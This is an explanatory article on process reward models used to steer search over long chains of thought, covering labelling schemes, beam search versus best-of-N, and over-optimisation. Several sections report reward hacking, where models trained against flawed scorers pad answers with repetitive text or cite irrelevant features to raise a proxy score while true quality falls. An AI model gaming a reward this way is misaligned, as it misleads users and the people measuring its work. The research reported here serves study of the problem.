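# Process reward models in long chain-of-thought search: why step quality can peak and decline, and whether stopping early fixes it

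## What is a process reward model, and how does it steer a search?

A process reward model (PRM) is a trained model that scores the intermediate steps of a language model's reasoning. Researchers built the first ones for mathematics, where solutions have many steps and one bad step can spoil the rest, and have since extended them to program code, web navigation and medicine. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe two uses. During training, step scores can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. After training, with the language model fixed, they can help determine which of several attempts get more computation. This second use, search, is meant to avoid spending computation on finishing solutions that already contain a mistake. In practice, the guidance has been unreliable. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search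 in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that guided search starts ahead of plain repeated sampling but falls behind as the number of solutions grows.

A PRM scores the chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Researchers split this reasoning into steps, and each step, usually a paragraph that ends in a blank line, gets its own score. A prefix is a partial solution, consisting of the problem and everything up to some step.

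Chains of thought used to be short and linear. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, many models have written chains thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, in which the model explores, rechecks its steps and corrects itself. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports average lengths of 2,339 tokens on grade-school problems and 12,908 on problems from AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students. The number of words that signal second thoughts, such as "reconsider", rose from 2.5 to 12 per solution.

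Models do not always correct a mistake when they recheck their work. One sample solution that Yang and colleagues print concerns a point C on a 120-degree arc over a chord AB. The solution gives the angle ACB as 60 degrees, continues with "Wait, no", reasons again and gets 60 again. The right value is 120, because the angle at C spans the other 240 degrees of the circle. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that training on text full of reflection raised accuracy by improving the first answer, not by enabling models to repair a wrong one. Still, models do sometimes repair their mistakes, and this makes steps harder to score. A mistake in a short chain usually goes uncorrected, but one in a long chain may or may not matter by the end.

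An outcome reward model avoids that difficulty by scoring only the finished solution. Its training data are cheap, since a program can compare each sampled answer with the known one. A PRM gives a score after every step. To build theirs, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, took a language model already tuned for mathematics, removed the layer that predicts the next token and put in a small one that outputs a single number, which they read off at the last token of each step. If *r* is that number, between 0 and 1, and *y* is the label in the training data, the usual training loss for the step is

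−[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)],

which is small when *r* is close to *y*. The PRM therefore learns to predict whatever *y* stands for, and *y* has stood for two quite different things.

### Is the step right, or is it promising?

The older kind of label records whether a step is correct. In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 labels from people who read model-written solutions and marked individual steps. These labels are good but expensive to collect.

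In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) generated step labels automatically instead of using annotators. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and estimated it by having a language model complete the solution from that step eight times. The soft label is the fraction of completions that end in the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 if none does. If two of the eight completions succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. Both are value labels, meaning they measure whether the steps so far can lead to the right answer, whereas a correctness label records whether the step itself is correct. Zhang and colleagues would use the name PRM only for models that predict correctness and call the others value models, but people commonly call both PRMs. Language models acting as judges now supply correctness labels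 too, but according to *LeanPRM* (2026) most step labels still come from human annotators or from sampled continuations.

The two kinds of label can differ for the same step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a solution to the problem of finding the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution divides out 3 and then 7, which leaves 481, and its third step treats 481 as prime. An annotator would mark that step wrong, because 481 is 13 × 37. Suppose a model completes the solution from there eight times, and five of the completions go back, factor 481 and reach the right answer, 40. The soft label is then 5/8 and the hard label is 1.

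The five is invented, but trained PRMs do show this effect. A PRM that Xie and colleagues trained on completion labels gave the step 88.9 out of 100. They trained two more after a language model had removed the successes that depended on a later correction, and those gave it 42.6 and 35.8. The printed solution never corrects the step and ends with 484. The opposite error also occurs, when a good step gets a low score because the completing model makes a mistake later. The first PRM gave only 40.3 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23.

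Hard completion labels often disagree with human labels. Xie and colleagues compared them with the human labels in PRM800K, using seven different completing models, and the two agreed on 61% to 67% of steps. The labels also depend on the completing model. When Yang and colleagues labelled 1,000 solutions with two different completing models, the labels matched on 79% of steps, and on fewer in longer solutions.

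Xie and colleagues treat all this as noise because the correctness of a step should not depend on which model continues from it. That is surely right for checking a proof, but it is less clear for a search. A search needs a prefix from which this particular language model will get to the answer, and a wrong step that the model usually repairs does little more than slow the search. On that view, a value label is the better target, and the weakness of Math-Shepherd's labels is that they rest on eight samples, often from a different model than the one later used in the search.

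A search must keep a viable prefix, one from which the language model can still reach a correct answer. Viability is yes or no. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines a graded version, called success probability, as the chance that the model reaches the correct answer when it continues from the prefix. Neither can be observed directly, so Yu and colleagues sample 4 continuations on easy problems and 16 on harder ones, and count the prefix as viable if at least one succeeds. This method misses some viable prefixes, because if each continuation has a 5% chance of success, all 16 fail 44% of the time.

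### Expand, score, keep the best

PRM-guided beam search uses the scores before the solutions are complete. It has two settings: the beam width *K*, which is the number of prefixes kept at each selection, and *M*, the number of extensions per prefix. The search starts by sampling *K* × *M* first steps and keeping the best *K*. Each round then goes as follows:

1. From each of the *K* prefixes, the language model samples *M* possible next steps. The resulting *K* × *M* longer prefixes are the candidate pool.
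2. The PRM scores every prefix in the pool.
3. The search keeps the *K* with the highest scores and discards the others for good.
4. If some of the survivors have not reached an answer, the search goes back to the first instruction.
5. Once all have, it returns the answer of the highest-scoring solution, or takes a vote among them.

Park and colleagues point out that only the order of the scores matters here. Doubling or halving every score would not change the search. An error harms the search when it ranks a worse prefix above a better one near the cutoff for keeping prefixes.

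Suppose a beam search is working on the 10101 problem again, with a beam width of two and three extensions per prefix. Prefix A has established that 10101 = 3 × 3367, and prefix B has rewritten 10101 as 100² + 100 + 1. For simplicity, assume that the language model never revisits a step, so it cannot recover from a false one.

| Extension | Next step | Viable? | PRM score | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
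| A1 | 3367 = 7 × 481, and 481 is prime | No | 0.88 | Survives |
| A2 | 3367 is prime | No | 0.35 | Discarded |
| A3 | 3367 = 13 × 259, and 259 is prime | No | 0.74 | Survives |
| B1 | 100² + 100 + 1 = 101² − 10² = 91 × 111 | Yes | 0.62 | Discarded |
| B2 | 100² + 100 + 1 has no factors, so 10101 is prime | No | 0.12 | Discarded |
| B3 | 100² + 100 + 1 = (100 + 1)² = 101² | No | 0.41 | Discarded |

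B1 is the only good step in the pool, and it leads in one more line to 3 × 7 × 13 × 37 and the answer 40. Its score falls 0.12 short of the cutoff, so no later score can bring it back, and the search will return 484 from A1 or 262 from A3. The PRM ranked B1 above three of the five false steps, but with a beam width of two, two overrated steps are enough to push out a good one. Here both come from prefix A, so the search also loses prefix B's whole approach.

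If the model can revisit its steps, as in a long chain of thought, A1 becomes viable again because a later step may test 481. Losing B1 is then no longer fatal. Whether 0.88 is the right score for A1 now depends on how often the model would make that test, which is very hard to tell from the text of the step.

### The methods to beat

Other methods, unlike beam search, wait until the solutions are complete before choosing among them. In best-of-N, the language model writes N solutions independently, a reward model scores them, and the method returns the one with the highest score. Majority voting samples several complete solutions and returns the most common answer, so it needs no reward model. Wang and colleagues also tried a hybrid, which adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

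All of these methods can only pick from what the model has written, so their accuracy can't exceed coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled solution is correct. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from a mathematics model with seven billion parameters. Across seven benchmarks, coverage averaged 74.7% and majority voting averaged 66.2%, so a perfect selector would have gained 8.5 percentage points over majority voting.

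If each of the six lines in the example ran to its end, one would give the correct answer, 40, so the problem would count as covered. Majority voting would not find that answer, because the six lines would give six different answers. Best-of-six would find it only if the finished B1 solution outscored the finished A1 solution. That may not happen, but B1 would still be a candidate, and its whole argument could be scored.

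For a fair comparison, the methods should generate the same number of steps. If solutions run to 20 steps, a search with these settings generates six steps a round, or 120 in all, and produces two finished solutions. Independent sampling could produce six solutions with the same 120 steps, so the search should be compared with best-of-six rather than best-of-two. Yu and colleagues match the methods by the number of finished solutions, which favours the search, but the search still falls behind.

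Best-of-N selection needs one score per solution, but a PRM scores every step. Common ways to combine the step scores are to take the last score, the minimum, the average or the product, and these can select different solutions. For example, suppose one four-step solution has scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, and another has 0.7 at all four steps. The minimum selects the second solution, while the other three methods select the first.

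| | Last | Minimum | Average | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

The minimum prefers the steady solution and the other three prefer the one with the dip. Which is right depends on what the 0.4 means, and so on the labels. If each score is the probability that the step is correct, a single weak step should sink the solution, and the product or the minimum makes sense. If each score estimates the chance of success from that point on, the last one already takes in everything before it, and multiplying them counts the same evidence repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues make this argument and tested it: PRMs trained on completion labels did best with the last score, and those trained on correctness labels did better with the product or the minimum. (Wang and colleagues, who introduced the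 eight completions, had used the minimum.)

The choice is not always so important. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) ran best-of-8 on 23 sets of mathematics problems. They used a PRM that Zhang and colleagues had trained on labels where completions and a language-model judge agreed. Accuracy was 72.7% with the last score and between 72.0% and 72.2% with the other three, differences that were not significant. Taking the maximum was clearly worse, at 68.8%.

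Some of these rules work poorly on long chains of thought. The product of the step scores shrinks as the chain grows, even if step quality stays the same. Twenty steps at 0.95 give 0.36, and two hundred give about 0.00003. Taking the minimum assumes that a chain is correct only if every step is, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) starts from this principle. Applied literally, it penalizes a solution for an error that a later step corrected. To avoid this, the paper treats the reasoning as a graph of claims that later steps may change or delete, so that a withdrawn claim no longer counts.

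### The score is a stand-in

The true reward in a search is a correct solution. There is no answer key to check against during the search, so the search maximises a proxy reward, a score the PRM has learned to give in place of the true reward. Step quality means how good a step actually is, which can differ from the score the PRM gives it.

As long as the proxy reward and the true reward mostly agree, choosing high scores gets good steps. Over-optimisation happens when selection for the proxy reward is so strong that the true reward stops rising or starts to fall. Enlarging the candidate pool strengthens selection. With thirty extensions per prefix instead of three, the example would probably contain more viable steps. It would also contain more false steps that score above 0.74 by luck, and the search would still keep only two candidates. A long chain of thought also strengthens selection,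 because it repeats the choice dozens or hundreds of times, each time among extensions of the candidates kept earlier. The scores can then stay high to the end while the steps get worse.

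## Does PRM-guided search beat simpler methods?

PRM-guided search usually beats independent sampling when the budget is small, and usually loses its lead as the budget grows. In a comparison across 23 sets of mathematics problems, beam search scored slightly lower than best-of-8 despite generating more text. Search has improved results on long chains of thought in tests that used a scorer trained on such chains and made only a few selections per solution. Most of this evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, released between 2023 and early 2025, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

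### An early lead that fades

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared PRM-guided beam search with best-of-N on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. It used PaLM 2-S*, a 2023 Google model of undisclosed size. The model's solutions were short, and the search ran for at most 40 steps.

They first trained a PRM on the human-labelled PRM800K dataset and found that even best-of-N could exploit it. They suspected that the labels did not transfer because the labelled solutions came from GPT-4 rather than PaLM 2. So they trained another PRM on completion labels, with PaLM 2 completing the solutions.

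The comparison gave both methods similar amounts of compute. With a budget of *N*, best-of-N writes *N* solutions, while the search generates *N* candidate steps in each round, so both generate about the same number of steps. Both also chose their final answer by the same vote, weighted by the PRM's scores.

At small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. As the budget rose towards 256, the lead shrank, and beam search often fell below best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worse than either. It writes up to three further steps after each candidate and scores the candidate by where those steps lead, which should give a better estimate. But each candidate then takes up to four times as much compute, so the same budget may cover as few as a quarter as many candidates. Lookahead search also optimizes more strongly for the PRM's score. Snell and colleagues mention both as explanations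 for its weaker performance, but their results do not separate them.

The solutions that search produced at large budgets suggest that over-optimisation was at least part of the problem. Some ended in repetitive steps that added almost no information, and others were only one or two steps long. These solutions may have received high PRM scores because restating a correct result introduces no new errors, and a two-step solution has few steps that could score badly.

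How well each method works depends heavily on problem difficulty, which average scores don't show. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often PaLM 2 solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as the budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-N did not. In the next two groups, beam search stayed ahead of best-of-N. In the hardest group, no method made much progress.

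Their explanation is that on an easy problem the PRM already judges most candidates correctly, so further selection mainly amplifies its errors. On a harder problem the model seldom writes a good solution unaided, so even an imperfect score is useful guidance. This suggests choosing the method by difficulty. Doing so roughly matched best-of-64 with only 16 generations, but that count leaves out the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty. The approach saves compute overall only if difficulty can be estimated with much less compute.

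Later work supports the point that the best method depends on the case. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best way to use a compute budget depends heavily on the language model, the PRM and the problem's difficulty. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated over thirty billion tokens with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that no single strategy was best in every case.

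### When more solutions help less

If search stops improving, either the language model has stopped producing viable prefixes or the scorer is ranking them too low to be kept. Yu and colleagues tried to find out which, using Mistral 7B (2023) and DeepSeekMath 7B (early 2024), each fine-tuned on the benchmark's training problems. They ran some searches with a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and others with an outcome value model, which learns only from whether finished solutions are correct but can estimate a prefix's chance of success.

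The comparison is of coverage, not accuracy. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, PRM-guided search had over 20 percentage points higher coverage than unguided sampling when each produced one solution. By 16 solutions the search had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, it trailed by around 30 points at 32 solutions.

The gap also varied with the difficulty levels that MATH assigns to its problems. These are the figures for DeepSeekMath 7B, in percentage points of coverage gained or lost by searching instead of sampling independently:

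| Scorer and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRM, 1 solution | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM, 32 solutions | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |
| Outcome value model, 1 solution | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model, 32 solutions | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |

The outcome value model did better than the PRM at every level. Yu and colleagues think missing and noisy labels in the Math-Shepherd data may partly explain this. Both models did worse on unfamiliar problems. When level 5 problems were left out of the training data and then used for testing, the value model's deficit at 32 solutions grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points, and the PRM's grew from 37.8 to 39.1.

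This need not contradict Snell and colleagues, who found search most useful on fairly hard problems, because the two teams measured different things. Snell and colleagues measured whether the final answer was right, and a method can produce a correct attempt on more problems without choosing better final answers. On an easy problem, 32 independent attempts will probably include a correct one and so will most searches, which leaves little room for a gap in coverage. On a hard problem, each further independent attempt still has a fair chance of being the first correct one.

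Measuring coverage puts beam search at a disadvantage. The 32 solutions from a search descend from the few prefixes that survived the early rounds, so they may share most of their text. A fatal error in a shared prefix makes all of them wrong, whereas independent solutions fail separately. As Yu and colleagues argue, coverage is what matters when a program can check every solution, as with formal proofs or code with tests. Accuracy after selection matters more to someone who needs a single answer, and a search could improve that accuracy while lowering coverage.

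The comparison favours the search, though, because the search uses more computation. It samples eight extensions of each prefix it keeps, so a search that ends with 32 solutions generates 256 candidate steps a round, against 32 for independent sampling. The search's early lead is therefore partly due to extra computation. When each method produces one solution, the search picks among eight candidates at every step, while independent sampling gets a single attempt. A fairer baseline would be best-of-8 with the same PRM, which the paper does not report. A search that ends with 32 solutions uses about as much computation as 256 independent samples, so its deficit in coverage would be even larger if both methods used the same amount.

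Yu and colleagues then examined searches that found no correct solution. These searches used the outcome value model's scores to keep 8 prefixes from a pool of 64. In 77% to 89% of the unsolved problems, depending on the model and benchmark, the pool contained viable prefixes but the search kept none of them. In the rest, the language model had at some point produced no viable prefix. Yu and colleagues expect PRM-guided search to behave similarly but did not repeat the analysis for it. The percentages are approximate because sampled continuations miss some viable prefixes.

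Another test covered only the first selection, from pools of up to 256 candidate steps. Larger pools contained a viable prefix on more problems, but the share of problems on which the scorer kept one rose only slightly, stopped rising or fell. Keeping more prefixes narrowed this gap, though it remained substantial even with a beam width of 16. Over whole searches with the beam width fixed at 8, drawing more candidates did not raise coverage and sometimes lowered it. So the problem is mostly selection, at least for these models and scorers.

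### Similar accuracy at a higher price

Cinquin and colleagues compared accuracy instead of coverage, with a stronger pair of models. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a language model from 2024, and the PRM its developers released for it in early 2025. Both have seven billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracy over 23 problem sets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Best-of-8, using the last step's score | 72.7% |
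| Beam search, keeping 4 prefixes | 71.9% |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% |
| Majority vote among 8 solutions | 71.4% |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% |
| Coverage of 8 solutions | 79.8% |

The 0.8-point difference between best-of-8 and beam search is not statistically significant (p = 0.189 in a paired test across the problem sets). The methods may still differ, but this result gives no reason to spend the extra compute on beam search. Beam search drew six extensions from each of its four prefixes, or 24 candidate steps a round against 8 for best-of-8, and generated considerably more tokens overall, although its final solutions were shorter.

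Majority voting, which uses no reward model, came within half a point of beam search. It was significantly worse than best-of-8, so using the PRM to score finished solutions did help. Coverage was 7.1 points higher than best-of-8, so on many problems the model had written a correct solution but the PRM scored a wrong one higher.

The greedy searches are informative because they follow the scores most directly, keeping only the highest-scoring prefix after each step. If the PRM ranked steps well, choosing among 20 candidates should beat choosing among 6. Instead, accuracy went from 71.6% with 6 candidates to 71.2% with 20. A rule that adapted the number of candidates to the scores did no better.

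Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree, so it may keep returning to early steps. It did very badly, at 46.0%. Cinquin and colleagues note that it also finished fewer solutions than the other methods, so bad step choices may not explain the whole drop.

Monte Carlo tree search completes each new prefix, scores the finished solution and uses that score to decide where to search next. It had the best average rank of the tree searches, but not the best average accuracy. Its high rank fits the paper's finding that PRM scores track correctness better near the answer than far from it.

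The study covers one language model and one PRM, though its authors expect the result to extend to other PRMs with the same weaknesses. A more important limitation here is that Qwen2.5-Math writes conventional solutions that mostly proceed forwards, as did the models that Snell, Yu and their colleagues tested. None of these comparisons directly tests solutions that run to ten thousand tokens, with the model repeatedly revising its work.

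### A search that helped on long chains

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested search on long chains of thought and found that it improved results. The models, released by DeepSeek in January 2025, had been trained to reason using outputs from its much larger R1 model. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters. The test used 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

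Their scorer is a value model, also with 1.5 billion parameters, and they trained it without dividing solutions into steps. For each of about 45,000 problems, they sampled 14 solutions from four DeepSeek models of different sizes and cut each solution at four random points. The smallest model finished the solution from each cut. The value model learned to predict, at every token of these completions, whether the completion would turn out correct, wrong or unfinished. After filtering, this gave 2.5 million examples. This method takes much less compute than Math-Shepherd's, which needs several completions from every step, because a long solution split at line breaks can have hundreds of steps.

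The language model samples two blocks of 4,096 tokens from each prefix, and the search keeps the half of the results that the value model scores highest. At larger budgets, the search splits into several separate searches, which keeps the solutions more varied. The final answer comes from a vote over the finished solutions, weighted by their scores.

With the smallest model and a budget of 256 generations, search averaged 45.7% accuracy, compared with 19.4% for a single attempt. (The paper's abstract gives the budget as 64 generations, but its results table and main figure give 256.) Most of the gain came from voting. A plain majority vote among 256 independent solutions reached 39.7%, and weighting the votes by the value model's scores raised that to 43.2%. Search added the last 2.5 points with about the same amount of generation.

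Search's 2.5-point lead on 120 problems equals three problems. The average with search varied by about one point between runs, and the weighted vote's score varied by about 1.4 points under resampling. Search was ahead in all four competitions, so the gain may well be real, but it is modest.

### What made the difference?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same search with other scorers, which makes it possible to see how much the training data mattered:

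| Scorer | Weighted vote alone | Search, then weighted vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value model trained on long chains, 1.5 billion parameters | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Reward model trained to compare solutions, same data, 1.5 billion | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, 7 billion | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 7 billion | 39.8% | 40.2% |

The last row shows the PRM that Cinquin and colleagues used. It was barely better than a majority vote, and search added 0.4 points. The two smaller scorers, both trained on long chains, gained more from search, probably because the older PRMs were never trained to judge solutions like these. Wang, Zhou and colleagues give the same explanation.

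The size of the blocks mattered as well. On AIME 2024 they tried blocks from 16 to 16,384 tokens. Accuracy peaked at 4,096 and fell when they made the blocks smaller. Since the models stop at about 16,000 tokens, a solution contains at most four blocks of the best size, and the search chooses only a few times before it ends. This makes it a rather different method from a beam search that selects after every paragraph. It sits between that and best-of-N, and it gives an imperfect scorer far fewer chances to discard a good prefix. (AIME 2024 is also one of the four test competitions, so the choice of block size was not entirely independent of the test.)

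Search did not bring the same benefit when best-of-N selection replaced the final vote. Unlike best-of-N, which selects the highest-scoring solution, a vote can recover when the scorer overrates one bad solution, provided that the other solutions do not reach the same wrong answer.

There is still good evidence that the value model's scores helped the search choose better prefixes. In another test, the search picked its intermediate blocks at random and kept everything else the same, including the weighted vote. Accuracy was lower at every budget. When half of the separate searches used random choices and half used the value model, accuracy was roughly in between.

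Part of the benefit may come from finishing more solutions within the length limit rather than from better mathematics. Up to half of the unguided solutions hit the limit, often before reaching an answer. The value model had learned to treat unfinished solutions as failures, and the searched solutions were shorter, averaging 11,219 tokens against 12,793. A search that only avoided rambling would therefore add more answers to the vote. The paper's examples partly fit this explanation, since the selected blocks tend to be direct and the rejected ones wander or resort to trial and error.

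The results for larger models are harder to interpret because the only baseline is plain majority voting. For the smallest model, weighting the votes accounted for more than half of the gain over plain voting, so it is unclear how much search itself helped the larger ones. With the same value model guiding a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a budget of 128, search scored 56.4% and plain voting 50.5%. With 14 billion parameters and a budget of 64, the figures were 61.0% and 59.6%. On AIME 2025, the 14-billion-parameter model did worse with search, scoring 59.6% against 67.0% with plain voting. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that its reasoning was becoming too unlike the value model's training data.

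The positive result is therefore compatible with the negative ones. Search helped when the PRM had been trained on long chains, was applied rarely, and was not the only basis for choosing the final answer. With an older PRM, the same procedure barely improved on voting.

### When the score rises and accuracy falls

Accuracy comparisons can show that a search has stalled, but not what happened to the score. Some training experiments track both. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its outputs earn more reward. This can optimize against the scorer much more strongly than search does, because search only chooses among outputs from a fixed model.

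Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, tested several scorers in both settings. For search, they raised the number of candidates from 4 to 100 and measured accuracy on 500 MATH problems:

| Language model and scorer | 4 | 8 | 20 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, standard PRM | 52.1% | 55.7% | 59.9% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, conditional reward model | 56.1% | 60.6% | 62.9% | 64.1% |
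| Llama 3.1 8B, standard PRM | 37.9% | 39.7% | 40.1% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, implicit PRM | 37.1% | 38.7% | 37.1% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, conditional reward model | 40.2% | 41.0% | 42.1% | 41.0% |

Both language models date from 2024. With Qwen, the standard PRM gained almost nothing from the last fivefold increase in candidates. With Llama, the implicit PRM, which learns its step scores from the correctness of whole solutions, ended lower than it began. The conditional reward model, the paper's own proposal, did best, although with Llama it also slipped at the largest budget. These figures compare scorers only within beam search, so they don't show whether the better scorer would make beam search preferable to best-of-N.

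The conditional reward model estimates, at each step, the probability *h* that the solution has just made its first unrecoverable error, given that it had made none before. The chance that the solution is still on course after *t* steps is then

(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₜ).

In training, each step receives a reward of log(1 − *h*), which is never above zero, so extra steps cannot add positive reward.

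That property may matter because the other scorers failed by rewarding extra text. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against a standard PRM, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy declined, and the model's answers became excessively long and largely repetitive. A PRM trained to rank neighbouring steps produced the same result. Training against the conditional reward model avoided this collapse. These results come from training, not search, but they resemble the repetitive endings that Snell and colleagues saw when they searched with PaLM 2, where the scorer also rewarded text that did nothing to solve the problem.

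Mathematics is a limited test of this problem because a program can check the final answer but usually cannot measure exactly how good the reasoning was. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by having models explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, with 124,416 possible combinations. A program can go through every combination and list the smallest sets of features that are enough to determine the decision. The true reward is high when an explanation cites the features that matter and leaves out those that do not.

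The researchers then trained a four-billion-parameter model on a flawed proxy reward that checked whether the cited features were sufficient for the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to exploit this by citing almost everything. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three determined the decision.

After 150 training steps, the proxy reward was 0.940, but the true reward on 96 test cases had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training the same model on the true reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871, averaged over two runs. The model could therefore learn the task, and the proxy caused the decline.

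Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues found that this proxy preferred the worse of two explanations in about 21% of pairs. A scorer can thus rank most pairs correctly and still lead a model in the wrong direction, if its mistakes consistently reward something the model can easily do more of. Random errors in the reward weakened learning but didn't produce the same padding. Using a language model as the judge did no harm in this experiment.

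In ten replication runs with other settings, including a second model family, the flawed proxy always did worse than the true reward, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. The size of the difference varied too much to generalise. Applying it to beam search would be especially risky, because training can make a model pad its explanations more often, whereas search over a fixed model can select padded explanations only as often as the model writes them.

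## What rises and then falls in a long chain of thought?

*Reasoning Is Not a Race* (Zhang, Gao et al., 2025) attributes the weak results of PRM-guided beam search on long chains of thought to "step quality degradation". It reports that expected step quality is a concave function of position in the chain, so that it either rises to a single peak and then falls, or falls from the start. It proposes stopping the search near the peak. The abstract does not define step quality, name the models or give the positions of the peaks, so readers cannot examine the measurements from it. The definition matters because some measures of quality tend to fall in any long chain, with or without a PRM, and at least one cannot fall on average unless something interferes with the sampling.

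Two other curves in this literature can also rise and then fall:

| Measure | Plotted against | What a fall means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step quality | Position in the chain | Later steps are worse than earlier ones |
| Final accuracy | Length of the reasoning | Longer solutions are right less often |
| Final accuracy | Number of candidates searched | Extra search makes the answers worse |

Only the curve of step quality against position shows step quality degradation, and accuracy need not follow that curve. A model that finds the right answer and then rechecks it for fifty paragraphs is adding useless steps, but its accuracy stays the same. Accuracy can also fall with length simply because hard problems take longer.

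A stopping rule requires only that quality have a single peak. Concavity is a stronger claim because it means that each change in quality is no greater than the one before, so once quality has dropped by 0.01 in one step, it must drop by at least 0.01 in every later step. At that rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, quality would go from 0.8 to zero within 80 steps. Long chains can have hundreds of steps, so either the decline is very slow or the curve is only roughly concave.

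### The shape depends on the definition

Suppose step quality means success probability, the chance of reaching a correct answer from a given prefix. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) point out in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that it has no predictable trend in unguided sampling. If a prefix has a 50% chance of success, the next step might raise it to 70% or lower it to 30%, but the average over all possible next steps is still 50%, because the original 50% was already an average over those steps. (Such a process is called a martingale.) Averaged over all chains, with finished ones counted as 1 if correct and 0 if not, success probability therefore stays level throughout.

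The success probability of an individual chain can still rise and fall a lot. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimated success probability along chains for AIME 2024 problems by completing each prefix 128 times. Among chains that ended in the right answer, they classed 36% of those from Qwen3-32B as monotonic, and 15% of those from the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Sharp drops, which they call tangents, occurred in 18% of the Qwen3-32B chains and 41% of the Qwen3-0.6B chains. These drops often came from approaches that looked promising but led nowhere. They also prove that success probability rises on average in chains that end correctly. Since the average over all chains is level, it must fall on average in chains that end wrong.

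In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) count a prefix as viable if any correct solution begins with it. Once a prefix isn't viable, no extension of it can be, because a correct solution that began with the longer prefix would also begin with the shorter one. The share of viable prefixes in unguided sampling therefore can't rise as the chains get longer.

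Quality could also mean progress. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives a step credit only if it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer above its previous best. If confidence goes from 20% to 60%, 50%, 60% and then 90%, only the first step to 60% and the step to 90% earn credit. Redundant steps get zero, so this measure will tend to decline late in a chain even when nothing goes wrong.

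| Meaning of step quality | Average over unguided chains, as position increases |
| --- | --- |
| Success probability | Stays level |
| Viability | Stays level or falls |
| Progress beyond the previous best | Tends to fall once the model has found the answer |
| Accuracy if the model had to answer now | Can rise or fall |
| Correctness of the step itself | Can rise or fall |

How much of the reported decline would occur without a PRM depends on whether Zhang, Gao and colleagues measured progress or success probability. If they measured progress, most of the decline could be ordinary redundancy. If they measured success probability, the search must have caused the decline, because unguided chains have none on average. Keeping prefixes at random would also leave success probability level, so the PRM would have to be choosing worse prefixes, on average, than a random draw from the candidate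 pool. Purely random scoring errors could not cause this, since they only make the selection more like a random draw, so the errors would have to favour bad prefixes.

### Does longer reasoning make answers worse?

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that many studies find accuracy rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then declines. Comparing long and short solutions across different problems provides little evidence about the cause, because the long solutions may belong to harder problems.

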